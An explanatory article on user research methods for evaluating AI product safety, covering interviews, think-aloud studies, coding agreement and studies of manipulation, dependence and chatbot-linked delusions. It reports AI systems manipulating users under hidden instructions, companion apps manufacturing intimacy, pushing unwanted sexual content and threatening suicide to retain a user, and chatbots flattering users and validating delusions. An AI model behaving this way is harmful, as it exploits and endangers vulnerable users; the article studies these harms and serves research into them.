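# User research methods for evaluating the safety and harms of AI products

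## What user research can show about the safety of an AI product

User research is the study of how people use a product, what they need from it and how it affects them, done by asking them questions, watching them and running experiments. Firms that make websites, banking apps and medical devices use it mainly to find out where customers get stuck. Researchers working on AI safety use the same methods to look for harm, which can arise when users trust a chatbot too much, overlook its mistakes, come to depend on it or deliberately use it to hurt someone.

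In most AI safety testing, a tester sends a question to a model and scores the answer, without studying the people who use the model. This works when the harm lies in the text itself, as with a racial slur, but works badly when the harm lies in how the text affects its reader. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes "interaction harms", which arise from a person's exchange with an AI over time and may not be visible in any single output. Software can find a manipulative sentence in a transcript, but learning whether it changed a reader's decision requires studying that reader.

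### Harmful outputs and harmful effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured both outputs and effects in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant first gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to push them towards one side. For one group, the instructions included manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, while for another they only gave the model a side to argue. The remaining participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead. The researchers then recorded who had changed their mind and who would act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition.

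In the policy conversations, the researchers found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. A test of outputs would rate the first version more than three times as bad. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how many people shifted their views or agreed to sign. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less persuasion, though this is only a correlation. The appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them on people who were already resisting.

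Orders to manipulate did make a difference. They strengthened more people's existing views about the investments and reversed more people's preferences between supplements. Akbulut and colleagues also hold that an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. The transcript is the right place to look for that kind of harm.

### What a single answer does not show

Ibrahim and colleagues explain that a test of single answers can miss an interaction harm because replies that are harmless alone can be harmful together. A chatbot that sides with a lonely user against a friend once does little damage, but if it does so every evening for a month, it may help to end the friendship. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports something close to this on one companion app, a product that plays the part of a friend or partner.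 Harm came less from hostile replies than from warm, curious ones that mirrored the user's feelings and so made harmful beliefs seem normal. The study used only five invented users.

In other cases the behaviour appears only after several turns. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claims to have feelings or a body, in five-turn conversations between four models and a language model playing a human user. For most of the 14, more than half of first appearances came in turns two to five. *CompanionSafe* (2026) likewise found, across ten models, that safety risks rose as conversations went on.

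Testing only single replies can underestimate some harms and overestimate others. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, found harm to what the study calls the pedagogical relationship in 6% to 29% of single replies, depending on the model, and in 50% to 96% of longer conversations. Informational harm was less common in longer conversations, falling from 61% to 12%.

A safety evaluation can be wrong if it doesn't account for who is reading the advice. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to rate chatbot advice on health and money. With no information about the user, the judge scored the advice 5 out of 7, or "safe". When the judge also had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with heavy debts and a chronic illness, the score dropped to 3. Nobody acted on the advice, so these scores are estimates of danger, not observed harm.

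Developers of benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare models, have responded with longer and more lifelike tests. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and had an AI judge check for 809 kinds of good or bad behaviour. The models avoided the harmful behaviours in 53.1% of evaluations. Human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Testing whole conversations is a real advance on scoring single replies, but it still measures only the models' behaviour, because the conversations involved no real people who could have come to depend on a model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that such scores must ultimately be connected to measured human outcomes.

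Researchers can connect the results of automated tests to people's responses, one behaviour at a time. To check their automated test, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk to either a very human-like or a barely human-like version of a chatbot, and found that people's impressions matched what the test predicted. The test can now serve as a cheap substitute for a study of those impressions, but not for a study of dependence, which they did not measure.

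### Who comes to harm

Ibrahim and colleagues sort harmful use into three cases, according to what the user wanted and who suffers:

- Misuse, where the user means harm. Their example is a user who plans a biological attack with a model's help. The word also covers breaking a rule the user knows applies, as when a student hands in a chatbot's essay in a course that forbids it.
- Harm to the user. Someone leans on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off seeing a professional.
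- Unintended harm to others. A manager trusts a biased model's judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision.

Harm to the user and unintended harm to others are both side effects, or unintended consequences of ordinary use. Side effects and misuse present different problems for researchers. People who misuse a product have reasons to hide it from a researcher. Side effects can harm people who don't use the product, and a study of users may miss them. For example, even a careful study of a hiring manager may never reach the applicant who lost the job.

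### Benchmarks, red teaming and chat logs

The idea that safety testing should include users predates the current generation of AI products. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had people work with four early language models on tasks such as crosswords and summaries. The models that scored best in tests without users did not always perform best when people used them. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided safety evaluation into three layers. For false information, the capability layer covers whether a model produces it, the human interaction layer covers whether people believe it, and the systemic layer covers whether it damages public knowledge. Their survey found that most of the tests that existed in October 2023 belonged to the capability layer and that tests of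 the other two were rare.

User research belongs to the human interaction layer, while benchmarks belong to the capability layer. Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a model to make it misbehave, also belongs mostly to the capability layer. But Weidinger and colleagues point out that researchers can also learn about users from red teaming if they record how much difficulty the attacker had, because a would-be misuser would face the same difficulty.

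Automated log analysis, in which software sorts the records of real conversations, comes closest to user research. Real people wrote the messages for their own reasons, and there are enough messages to reveal rare events. But logs don't record what users do after a conversation ends. If a log shows that someone asked about chest pain eleven times, researchers would still have to ask that person whether they saw a doctor.

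### Four questions and the methods that answer them

A company that suspects its chatbot is making users dependent needs to know what happens when people use the chatbot, why they use it as they do, how often dependence occurs, and whether the chatbot caused it. No single research method answers all four questions well.

| Method | Question it answers best | Use in the dependence case |
|---|---|---|
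| Interviews | Why? | Ask users what they turn to the chatbot for and what they have stopped doing themselves |
| Think-aloud studies | Why, at this moment? | Have users voice their thoughts while they work on a task with the chatbot |
| Surveys | How often? | Ask a large sample whether they have tried to cut down and failed |
| Field observation | What happens? | Watch when people reach for the chatbot during an ordinary day |
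| Laboratory experiments | What caused it? | Change one feature, such as the chatbot's warmth, and compare groups in a single session |
| Field experiments | What caused it, in ordinary life? | Give people different versions for several weeks and compare them at the end |

Experiments can answer the question about cause because they randomly assign participants to different versions, so the groups differ only by chance before the study starts. Many also have a control group that does not get what is being tested. For example, one trial compared people who sought medical advice from a chatbot with people who had no chatbot.

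### Measuring dependence

Whatever the method, the company must decide what to record. A self-report is what people say about their own thoughts, feelings or actions. For example, *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* used a student questionnaire that includes the item "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI". People may not notice or admit their dependence, however. A behavioural measure is a record of what people did, such as how many messages they sent. But a message count does not distinguish a programmer who uses the chatbot all day at work from someone who cannot choose a restaurant without it.

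Two self-report measures of the same thing can disagree. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 chatbot users in the US aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 agreed that they were dependent. Those 74 mostly disagreed with the items on existing questionnaires for AI dependence. They reported more frequent use than the others (several times a day against several times a week), but not significantly longer sessions. The questionnaires may miss what dependence is like, or young adults may use the word for a heavy but harmless habit. Milton and colleagues favour the first explanation, and it fits the accounts of some participants, who describe handing over schoolwork and decisions and feeling their own skills fade. However, the study used a single question to classify users as dependent or non-dependent, and nobody checked the reported frequencies against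 actual use.

A measure lacks construct validity when it doesn't capture the thing it is named after. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found this problem throughout the field. One study's dependence scale combined difficulty in stopping, the feeling that ChatGPT is "like an intimate friend", and a preference for finding information with it. A contented user with that preference would score higher on dependence without showing any sign of harm.

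Internal validity is whether what the researchers varied caused the difference they found. (Weidinger and colleagues use the phrase differently, for a measure that covers only part of its target.) Most of the 37 studies were surveys that questioned people once and varied nothing. Where these surveys found that heavier or more compulsive users were also more depressed, Dagnino and colleagues could not tell which came first. The chatbot may lower people's mood, low mood may lead people to use the chatbot, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. Random assignment would rule out the last two explanations.

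A finding has external validity if it holds for other people, settings, products and times. More than half of the 37 studies drew on university students, and 17 took place in China, so their results may not apply to a company's middle-aged customers in Brazil. In the manipulation experiments, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed a statistically significant difference in how people responded. Products also change quickly, and the four models in the 2025 test of human-like behaviour have all had several successors.

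Ecological validity is how closely a study's tasks, setting and stakes match those of real use. It differs from external validity, and a study can have one without the other. A researcher who watches six students use their own chatbots in their own rooms has high ecological validity but little basis for claims about anyone else. Akbulut and colleagues had the opposite problem. They had many participants across three countries, but the funds, supplements and charities were invented, and the money at stake was a small bonus. Participants considering a donation could not leave the browser window to look up the charity, as a wary donor at home might well do. Some of this artificiality was ethically necessary, because researchers may not do people real harm in order to measure it. Some of it gave the researchers control. Because everyone stayed in the same window and faced the same choices, they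 could attribute differences between groups to the model, but they could say less about how the same model would affect someone who could search online or ask a friend.

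## Interviews and first-person accounts of harm

Interviewers cannot control the conditions in which a harm occurs, because it has already happened in the participant's own life, with a job or marriage at stake. They know only what the participant remembers and is willing to tell. The usual format is the semi-structured interview, in which the researcher raises the same topics with everyone but can change the order and ask unplanned follow-up questions.

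Those follow-up questions separate an interview from a questionnaire. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) call *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* a qualitative study, but its 192 participants filled in an online form with 4 multiple-choice and 11 open questions. One participant wrote of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". An interviewer could have asked what that person last used ChatGPT for and whether they had checked the answer. The testimonials that Milton and colleagues gathered from young adults also came from a form. Forms reach more people, though, and some people will type what they wouldn't tell a stranger in person.

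A research interview differs from a clinical assessment, in which a clinician examines a patient to diagnose and treat them. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His chatbot had apparently backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A researcher could have recorded his account of those chats, but it took a clinical assessment to establish that he was manic and that drugs had set off the episode.

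### From recruiting to coding

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied how AI companions behave towards young adults who are in romantic relationships with them. They recruited participants by advertising on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and by writing directly to people who had posted about their experiences. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries for an average of 66 minutes and paid them $30 each. Some of the relationships had already ended. By contrast, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which drew on 18 interviews, accepted only people who were still using such apps, which excluded anyone who had quit because the apps harmed them.

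The interviewer works from a guide, a list of topics and draft questions. Chen and Hiniker's guide covered how the participant's relationship with their companion had developed, how it had affected their life and how it had changed their view of relationships. Several questions were about specific events, such as a conflict with the companion and what happened in it, or a conversation that had made the participant feel closer to it. A question like "What happened the last time you tried to log off?" is harder to answer with an opinion than "Does your companion manipulate you?", which invites one, perhaps picked up from the news.

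Records help people remember. For *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media use, researchers began each of 16 interviews by showing the participant a dashboard of their past week, then asked about the sessions they regretted most and least. After their interviews, Chen and Hiniker invited their 16 participants to share screenshots of particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation, and 13 did.

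Follow-up questions should be neutral, such as "What did you do then?", and should not suggest an answer, as "Did that upset you?" does. In its interviewing guide, Washington State recommends repeating key points back to the person and reflecting their emotions. Repeating someone's words is fairly safe, but naming a feeling they haven't named can suggest it to them. Interview questions based on the researchers' own theory carry the same risk. *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026), a study of whether students of academic English tell their teachers about using AI, used an interview guide that followed a list of suspected causes, including fear of being judged. This ensured that every suspected cause came up, but a student who had never felt judged might have started looking for signs of it.

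Ryser and colleagues show how strong such an effect can be. Their form included an example of a hallucination, and some people who reported a serious loss of trust probably lost it while filling in the form. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

After the interviews, researchers code the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages ("hides use from partner", "chatbot asks user to stay") and grouping the labels into themes. Chen and Hiniker drew their labels from the material rather than from a preset list. Their three themes were that the companions manufactured intimacy, fostered mutual dependence and violated users' boundaries. The companions claimed to need the user's care, coaxed users into continuing and pushed unwanted sexual content. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

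Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are designed to hold on to users. Screenshots can confirm that a companion wrote a clingy message, but neither they nor the interviews can show why. Deliberate design is plausible for firms that profit when users invest in the relationship. However, a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might also produce similar messages without anyone at the company intending it. Researchers would need evidence from inside the company to distinguish between these explanations.

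### Checking agreement between coders

Coding involves judgement, so two people often code the same material independently and compare results. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 accounts and decide whether the person in each one concealed their chatbot use.

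| | Coder B: concealed | Coder B: not concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: concealed | 30 | 10 |
| Coder A: not concealed | 10 | 50 |

Two coders agreed on 80 of 100 accounts, and each labeled 40% of the accounts "concealed". If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "concealed" in 16% of accounts (0.4 × 0.4) and on "not concealed" in 36% (0.6 × 0.6), or 52% in all. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which means the coders achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance.

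The coders then settle their disagreements by discussion, as in *Before You Scroll Again*, or by asking a third person to decide. A high kappa means that two coders understood the accounts in the same way, but it isn't evidence that the accounts are true.

### What chat logs leave out

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and use chatbots for support. Participants wanted help that was immediate, did not judge them and let them open up at their own pace, which suggests they were not getting it elsewhere. Drawing on past therapy, they used chatbots for everyday worries or loneliness but considered them inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. Someone who limits their use this way might appear from chat logs to have only mild problems. Participants also often took steps to protect their privacy. If someone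 does this by leaving out or changing details, the log will be inaccurate.

Logs also don't show whom users are hiding their chatbot use from. In an interview published in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025), a fact-checker described saying nothing when a colleague said they hated AI, and explained, "I don't tell anyone my process." An employer who asked staff about AI use would undercount it, and could not check AI-assisted work that nobody had disclosed.

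What people do after the chat ends can matter most. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said long, intense chatbot use had detached them from reality. Participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or working intensively with the chatbot on grand theories. The chatbot praised the work, and participants sometimes came to treat it as an intellectual authority. Several came to believe it was sentient. Outside the chat, some publicised their discoveries, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. They lost sleep and money, and strained their relationships.

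The poster for the study, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), adds that participants rejected the concerns of people around them, including family. It also quotes someone who said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." Help designed for such users may fail if it advises them to give up chatbots altogether.

All nine accounts came from an online community for people with such experiences. Members of a community learn from each other how to tell their stories, so some of the similarity between the accounts may have arisen after the events they describe. Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking for dates, messages and other details that would not come from a shared story.

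### What 185 reports of harm can establish

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, collected reports through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them. In 95, people wrote about themselves, and in the other 90 they wrote about someone else, usually a relative or partner. Two clinicians coded each report, and a third settled disagreements. The clinicians found delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 39 mentioned admission to hospital, 31 mentioned the loss of a job, and four described a death by suicide.

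The two clinicians agreed in 70.8% of reports on whether delusions were present, with a kappa of 0.52. Morrin and colleagues suggest that brief accounts written after the event did not always make clear how firmly someone had held a belief. Agreement on whether the person had harmed others was 93.5%, but kappa was only 0.27. Such harm appeared in just five reports, so two clinicians who marked almost everything "not mentioned" would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance.

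There is no longer serious doubt that chatbots sometimes validate delusions. Any one of the 50 reports would be enough to show this if it were true. Nobody verified them, and the researchers had no contact details with which to try, but other kinds of evidence agree with them. Shah and Morrin's patient had chats that the clinicians could quote, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses conversations that users donated. The sources overlap somewhat, since the Human Line Project supplied some of those logs too, and one person may appear in both the logs and the reports.

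Of the 102 people with delusions, 58 had grandiose beliefs and 35 felt persecuted. Forty-seven believed that the AI was conscious, and 16 believed that they had made a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. Safety testers can use this list to write realistic test conversations, though it is unlikely to be complete. The proportions are less reliable, because people who feel persecuted may be less willing to describe their lives on a stranger's website. Morrin and colleagues suggest that grandiose beliefs may be more common because chatbots flatter people, but this difference in willingness could also help explain the gap.

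A personal account can show the order of events, such as that someone was using a chatbot for work before they began to believe it was conscious, but dates are harder to interpret. In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic (too eager to agree and flatter), and it also gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between chats. The timing is consistent with these changes contributing to the harm, but the reporting form opened in August, just as the media began to cover such cases. People tend to report recent events, so reports could have peaked around those months even if the product had not changed.

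These reports can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. Delusions appeared in 55.1% of them, but that is a share of people who went to a support group's website to report harm. The reports also contain no evidence of what fraction of affected people submitted one. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, and 126 of the reports concerned it. If one affected person in ten wrote in, those reports represent 1,260 people; if one in ten thousand did, they represent 1.26 million.

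Even percentages within the sample depend heavily on who filled in the form and what it asked. Isolation appeared in 84.4% of second-hand reports and 30.5% of first-hand ones. The form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, and listed isolation again among the harms to tick, which may explain part of the gap. Relatives may also have reported more severe cases, or noticed a withdrawal that the person did not.

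The overall figure for earlier mental illness is more misleading, because the form for second-hand reports did not ask about diagnoses. Across all reports, 32.4% mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 54.7% of reports from people writing about themselves.

The reports also cannot settle whether the chatbot caused the illness. A person who is becoming manic may sleep little and have grand ideas, and may spend the night talking to a chatbot for that reason. The people who filled in the form were on that website because they already believed that AI was involved. An account can make a causal story more believable, for example if the chatbot introduced an idea that the person had never had. But researchers would need a control group to learn whether that person would have become ill anyway.

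The validation figure cannot be used to work out how often the chatbot disagreed with a delusion. The clinicians did not code validation as clearly present in the other 52 reports with delusions, but the chatbot did not necessarily disagree in those cases. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and make no claim about frequency or cause. Doctors' reports of suspected side effects serve the same purpose for medicines by helping regulators decide what to investigate.

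### Interviews run by an AI

Interviews take time, and a study of nine or sixteen people will probably miss a harm that affects one user in a thousand. Anthropic has tried to address these limits with Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which its chatbot Claude conducts the interviews. Researchers set the goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers edit it. Claude then interviews each participant by text, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. In the first study, these interviews took 10 to 15 minutes. Afterward, Claude uses the transcripts to answer the research questions and pick out quotations, and a separate AI tool finds and counts themes. Anthropic says in its current description of the tool that researchers validate and interpret the findings.

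For that first study, Anthropic recruited 1,250 professionals through websites that pay people for small online tasks. In the general group of 1,000, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, in which a person and an AI do a task together, and 35% described it as automation, in which the AI does the task. Anthropic's analysis of real Claude conversations had found a more even split, with 47% of tasks classed as augmentation and 49% as automation.

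Anthropic offers five possible explanations for why interviewees described their use of Claude as more collaborative than it appears in the logs. The interviewees may differ from the users in the logs. They may edit Claude's output after the chat, which the logs don't record. They may use other companies' products for other tasks. Their reports may not match what they do, or they may see their use as more collaborative than it is.

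It may also be that nobody is mistaken, because the 65% counts people while the 47% counts tasks. Suppose two people each work through four tasks with Claude and a third hands ten over to it. Two thirds of these people mainly collaborate, but only 8 of the 18 tasks, or 44%, are collaborative.

The explanations have different consequences for safety. If people believe they are working alongside the AI but are handing work over to it, they may be missing its errors. The danger is smaller than the logs suggest if people carefully revise the AI's drafts afterwards. Comparing interviews and logs from the same people would remove the differences between samples. Anthropic's terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026 allow it to combine answers with aggregated summaries of users' Claude activity, but this would still not show what people did with a draft after copying it out of the chat.

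Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) shows that automated follow-up questions can change what a study finds. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Many first said they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families, so a survey without follow-up questions would have put them in the wrong category.

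About 12% of people interviewed also raised emotional dependence as a harm, and 5% had experienced or seen it themselves. Those who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One student had started telling Claude things they couldn't tell their partner and compared it to "an emotional affair". Another user had turned to Claude when a friendship became strained, and lost the friend.

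### What a company's AI may not hear

All the interviewees were active Claude users, so people who had closed their accounts after a bad experience, or who were in hospital that week, would not have taken part. Interviewing 80,000 people does not correct for this. Anthropic has since surveyed Americans in general, but respondents chose from lists of 17 hopes and 20 harms instead of giving the open answers that make interviews useful.

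The wording of questions can also affect whether people describe actual or hypothetical harms. Anthropic reports that people mostly spoke of benefits from experience, while their talk of harms was more often hypothetical, and takes this as a sign of how early AI adoption still is. But part of the pattern may come from the questions. The interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards the person's vision, which calls for an experience. For concerns, it asked about ways in which AI "could be developed" that would go against what they valued, which calls for a prediction. Anthropic acknowledges that asking about positive visions first may also have led people to dwell on the positive. A question such as "Has Claude ever made something in your life worse? What happened?" would have matched the question about benefits more closely.

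People may also hold back. Someone who uses Claude to write scam emails has a reason not to tell Claude, and someone who thinks of Claude as a friend may not want to criticise it. In the study of professionals, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7. They evidently found the conversation pleasant, but an interviewer who avoided awkward questions could get the same ratings. But Purohit and Heuer's participants valued chatbots partly because they didn't feel judged, so some people may admit more to Claude than to a human researcher.

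Claude also helped write the questions, asked them and classified the answers. If it tends to treat heavy emotional use as healthy, it could fail to follow up on a troubling remark and then code the same remark as positive. When Anthropic reused the interviews to study economic worries, it had Claude infer people's occupations and job fears from their answers. That count would miss a worried person who never mentioned their job, just as the 185 reports omit validation that nobody wrote down.

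Researchers could test for most of these problems. Human coders could independently code a sample of the transcripts and use kappa to measure their agreement with Claude. A company could randomly assign users to talk to Claude or to a person from outside the company, and compare how much harm they report to each. To reach people who have left, the company would have to write to former customers, preferably letting someone else ask the questions.

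## Think-aloud studies of people using AI

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they do a task, and researchers record their voice and screen. If someone accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot, the recording shows the answer, what the person said as they read it and what they did with it. Interviews depend on memory, so people can't report errors they didn't notice.

### Talking, thinking aloud and explaining

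The rules of the method come from the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who worked when many of their colleagues distrusted anything people said about their own minds. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that researchers can use such reports just as they use reaction times or eye movements, as long as they have a theory of how people produce them. In their theory, people can report what they are attending to, which they hold in a short-term memory with room for about four familiar items. People can't report well-practised steps that they carry out automatically, because those steps leave nothing in short-term memory.

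Ericsson and Simon sorted spoken reports into three levels by how much mental work comes between the thought and the words. In the hypothetical examples below, someone reads a chatbot's advice about painkillers.

| Procedure | What the person voices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Talk-aloud (Level 1) | Thoughts that are already in words | "Two tablets, every six hours" |
| Think-aloud (Level 2) | Those thoughts, plus images and sensations put into words | "The blue box, bathroom shelf" |
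| Explanation (Level 3) | Reasons, or only the kind of thought the researcher asked for | "I believe it because my doctor said something similar" |

They expected only Level 3 reports to change people's thinking. At Levels 1 and 2, people report only what they were already attending to, although putting an image into words may slow them down. At Level 3, people explain their thinking, which often requires new thoughts. Someone who accepts a dose from a chatbot without thinking about it has no reason in mind, so they have to look for one if a researcher asks. While looking, they may realise that the chatbot never asked about their other medicines, and catch an error they would have missed at home.

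Asking participants to report only one kind of thought has a similar effect. In Ericsson and Simon's example, a driver who must call out every traffic hazard has to keep comparing what they notice with the instruction. The instruction "Tell me whenever you doubt the chatbot" would likewise make people keep asking themselves whether they doubt it.

In a good think-aloud session, participants sound disjointed. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommended telling people to concentrate on the task and simply voice their thoughts, then giving them practice problems such as 24 × 36. A typical transcript contains fragments like "carry the 2" and "seven twenty". If someone speaks in complete sentences, they have probably begun explaining themselves to the researcher.

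Many user researchers apply the think-aloud method less strictly. TC Camp's *An International Survey of How User Researchers Actually Use Think-Aloud Protocols* describes a survey by Fan, Shi and Truong, who urged practitioners to return to practice sessions and minimal prompting. Most of the researchers they surveyed lacked the time to analyse their recordings properly.

### During the task or afterwards

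People can report their thoughts during the task (a concurrent report) or after it (a retrospective report). Retrospective reports don't disturb the task, and they work best moments after it, while some of the thoughts are still in short-term memory. After a long session, people forget details and confuse similar episodes. Ericsson and Simon warned that a broad question such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourages people to invent a theory of their own behaviour. To get reports that rely more on memory, a researcher can replay the recording and ask what the person was thinking when a particular answer from the AI appeared.

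Neither kind of report captures what a person never paid attention to, and people often don't notice that they are checking carelessly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted an AI's work without examining it. One said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another noticed the lapse only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. A think-aloud recording of these moments would probably contain no remark about the missing check. Other participants skipped checks knowingly and could have said so at the time.

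### Does speaking change performance?

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) call a spoken report reactive if speaking changes the thinking or slows it down, and nonveridical if the report describes the thinking inaccurately. Researchers can test for reactivity by comparing people who think aloud with people who do the same task in silence.

Fox, Ericsson and Best, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked in silence. For thinking aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence. All the procedures tended to make tasks take longer. These results strongly support Ericsson and Simon's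 distinction between thinking aloud and explaining one's thoughts, although Ericsson was testing his own theory. However, some experimenters have found that speaking hinders people when they recognise faces or solve puzzles that depend on sudden insight.

Usability researchers have found the same split on websites. Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen (2009), in *Scrutinising Usability Evaluation*, compared silent users with two groups who thought aloud. Those who followed Ericsson and Simon's rules took longer than the silent group but otherwise behaved much like it. Those who used the looser style common in industry, which includes explanations, also took longer, moved around the sites more and found the work more demanding.

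Thinking aloud can also change who stays in a study. In four online studies, the research firm MeasuringU randomly assigned 314 people either to think aloud or only to share their screen. According to its *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, 50% of the think-aloud group dropped out, compared with 19% of the other group. This attrition does more damage to the results if the people who leave differ from those who stay. In a study of medical chatbots, for example, people who are shy about their health might drop out first.

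For a study of missed AI errors, asking people for explanations is the most serious of these problems, because it will probably make them look more careful than they are. Even ordinary thinking aloud may do this a little. MeasuringU also found that people take longer over tasks when they think aloud, and Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked less when rushed.

### An hour with a health chatbot

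In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) ran think-aloud sessions with 15 people aged 21 to 78 to learn how much planning and self-monitoring people must do to get health information from a chatbot. One participant, P13, had never used a chatbot.

Participant P13 joined a video call that lasted about an hour and began with questionnaires. The researchers had worked with a doctor to write six scenarios, about allergies, insomnia, digestive trouble, migraine, diabetes and high blood pressure, and they gave each participant two at random. Each scenario appeared beside a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and looked like an ordinary commercial one. Participants had to imagine themselves in the situation, use the chatbot to learn about it and think aloud as they went.

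Several participants, including P13, began with questions whose answers they already knew, to find out whether they could trust the chatbot with personal details. P13 typed "what are migraines?", which in a chat log would look like a request for a definition. Later, P13 meant to ask about treatment, but the chatbot asked about lifestyle "and I just followed that instead," P13 said. Eight participants let the chatbot's suggested follow-ups direct the conversation. Ramesh and colleagues point out that such a detour can keep people from asking whether they need a doctor.

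Eleven of the 15 participants struggled to describe bodily sensations in a way they thought the chatbot would understand. Seven received more information than they expected, and one feared settling on the first cause in a list and becoming convinced "that that's what it is." Five compared the answers with familiar medical websites. Three asked the chatbot for sources, but some of these were too technical to help.

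Participants had scored an average of 16 out of 19 on a questionnaire about how well they monitor their own thinking. Ramesh and colleagues contrast these scores with the difficulties people voiced, which the scores did not reveal. But the two results may be compatible, since someone who monitors their thinking closely might notice more difficulties.

The interviewer asked participants to elaborate when something was unclear and encouraged them to explain how they wrote questions and interpreted answers. By Ericsson and Simon's standards, much of what they said was Level 3 verbalization. Their explanations help researchers learn why someone typed an odd question, but prompting for them makes the study weaker evidence of how carefully people read a chatbot's advice when nobody is questioning them. At home, for example, fewer than five participants might have opened a second website.

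The safeguards probably had a similar effect. The researchers presented every scenario as fictional, told participants not to treat the answers as clinical guidance and stepped in if anyone began applying them to their own health. This protected participants who actually had migraines or diabetes, but it also warned everyone at the start and removed the fear and urgency that might lead a sick person to accept the first reassuring answer.

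### Speaking while typing

Thinking aloud is harder while using a chatbot than while solving Ericsson and Simon's arithmetic problems, because the user has to compose one sentence while saying another. Many people will stop talking while they type, or will just read their prompt aloud, and the researcher learns nothing beyond what is in the chat log. They may do the same when they read a long reply, and a researcher who hears someone read a warning aloud still doesn't know whether they took it in.

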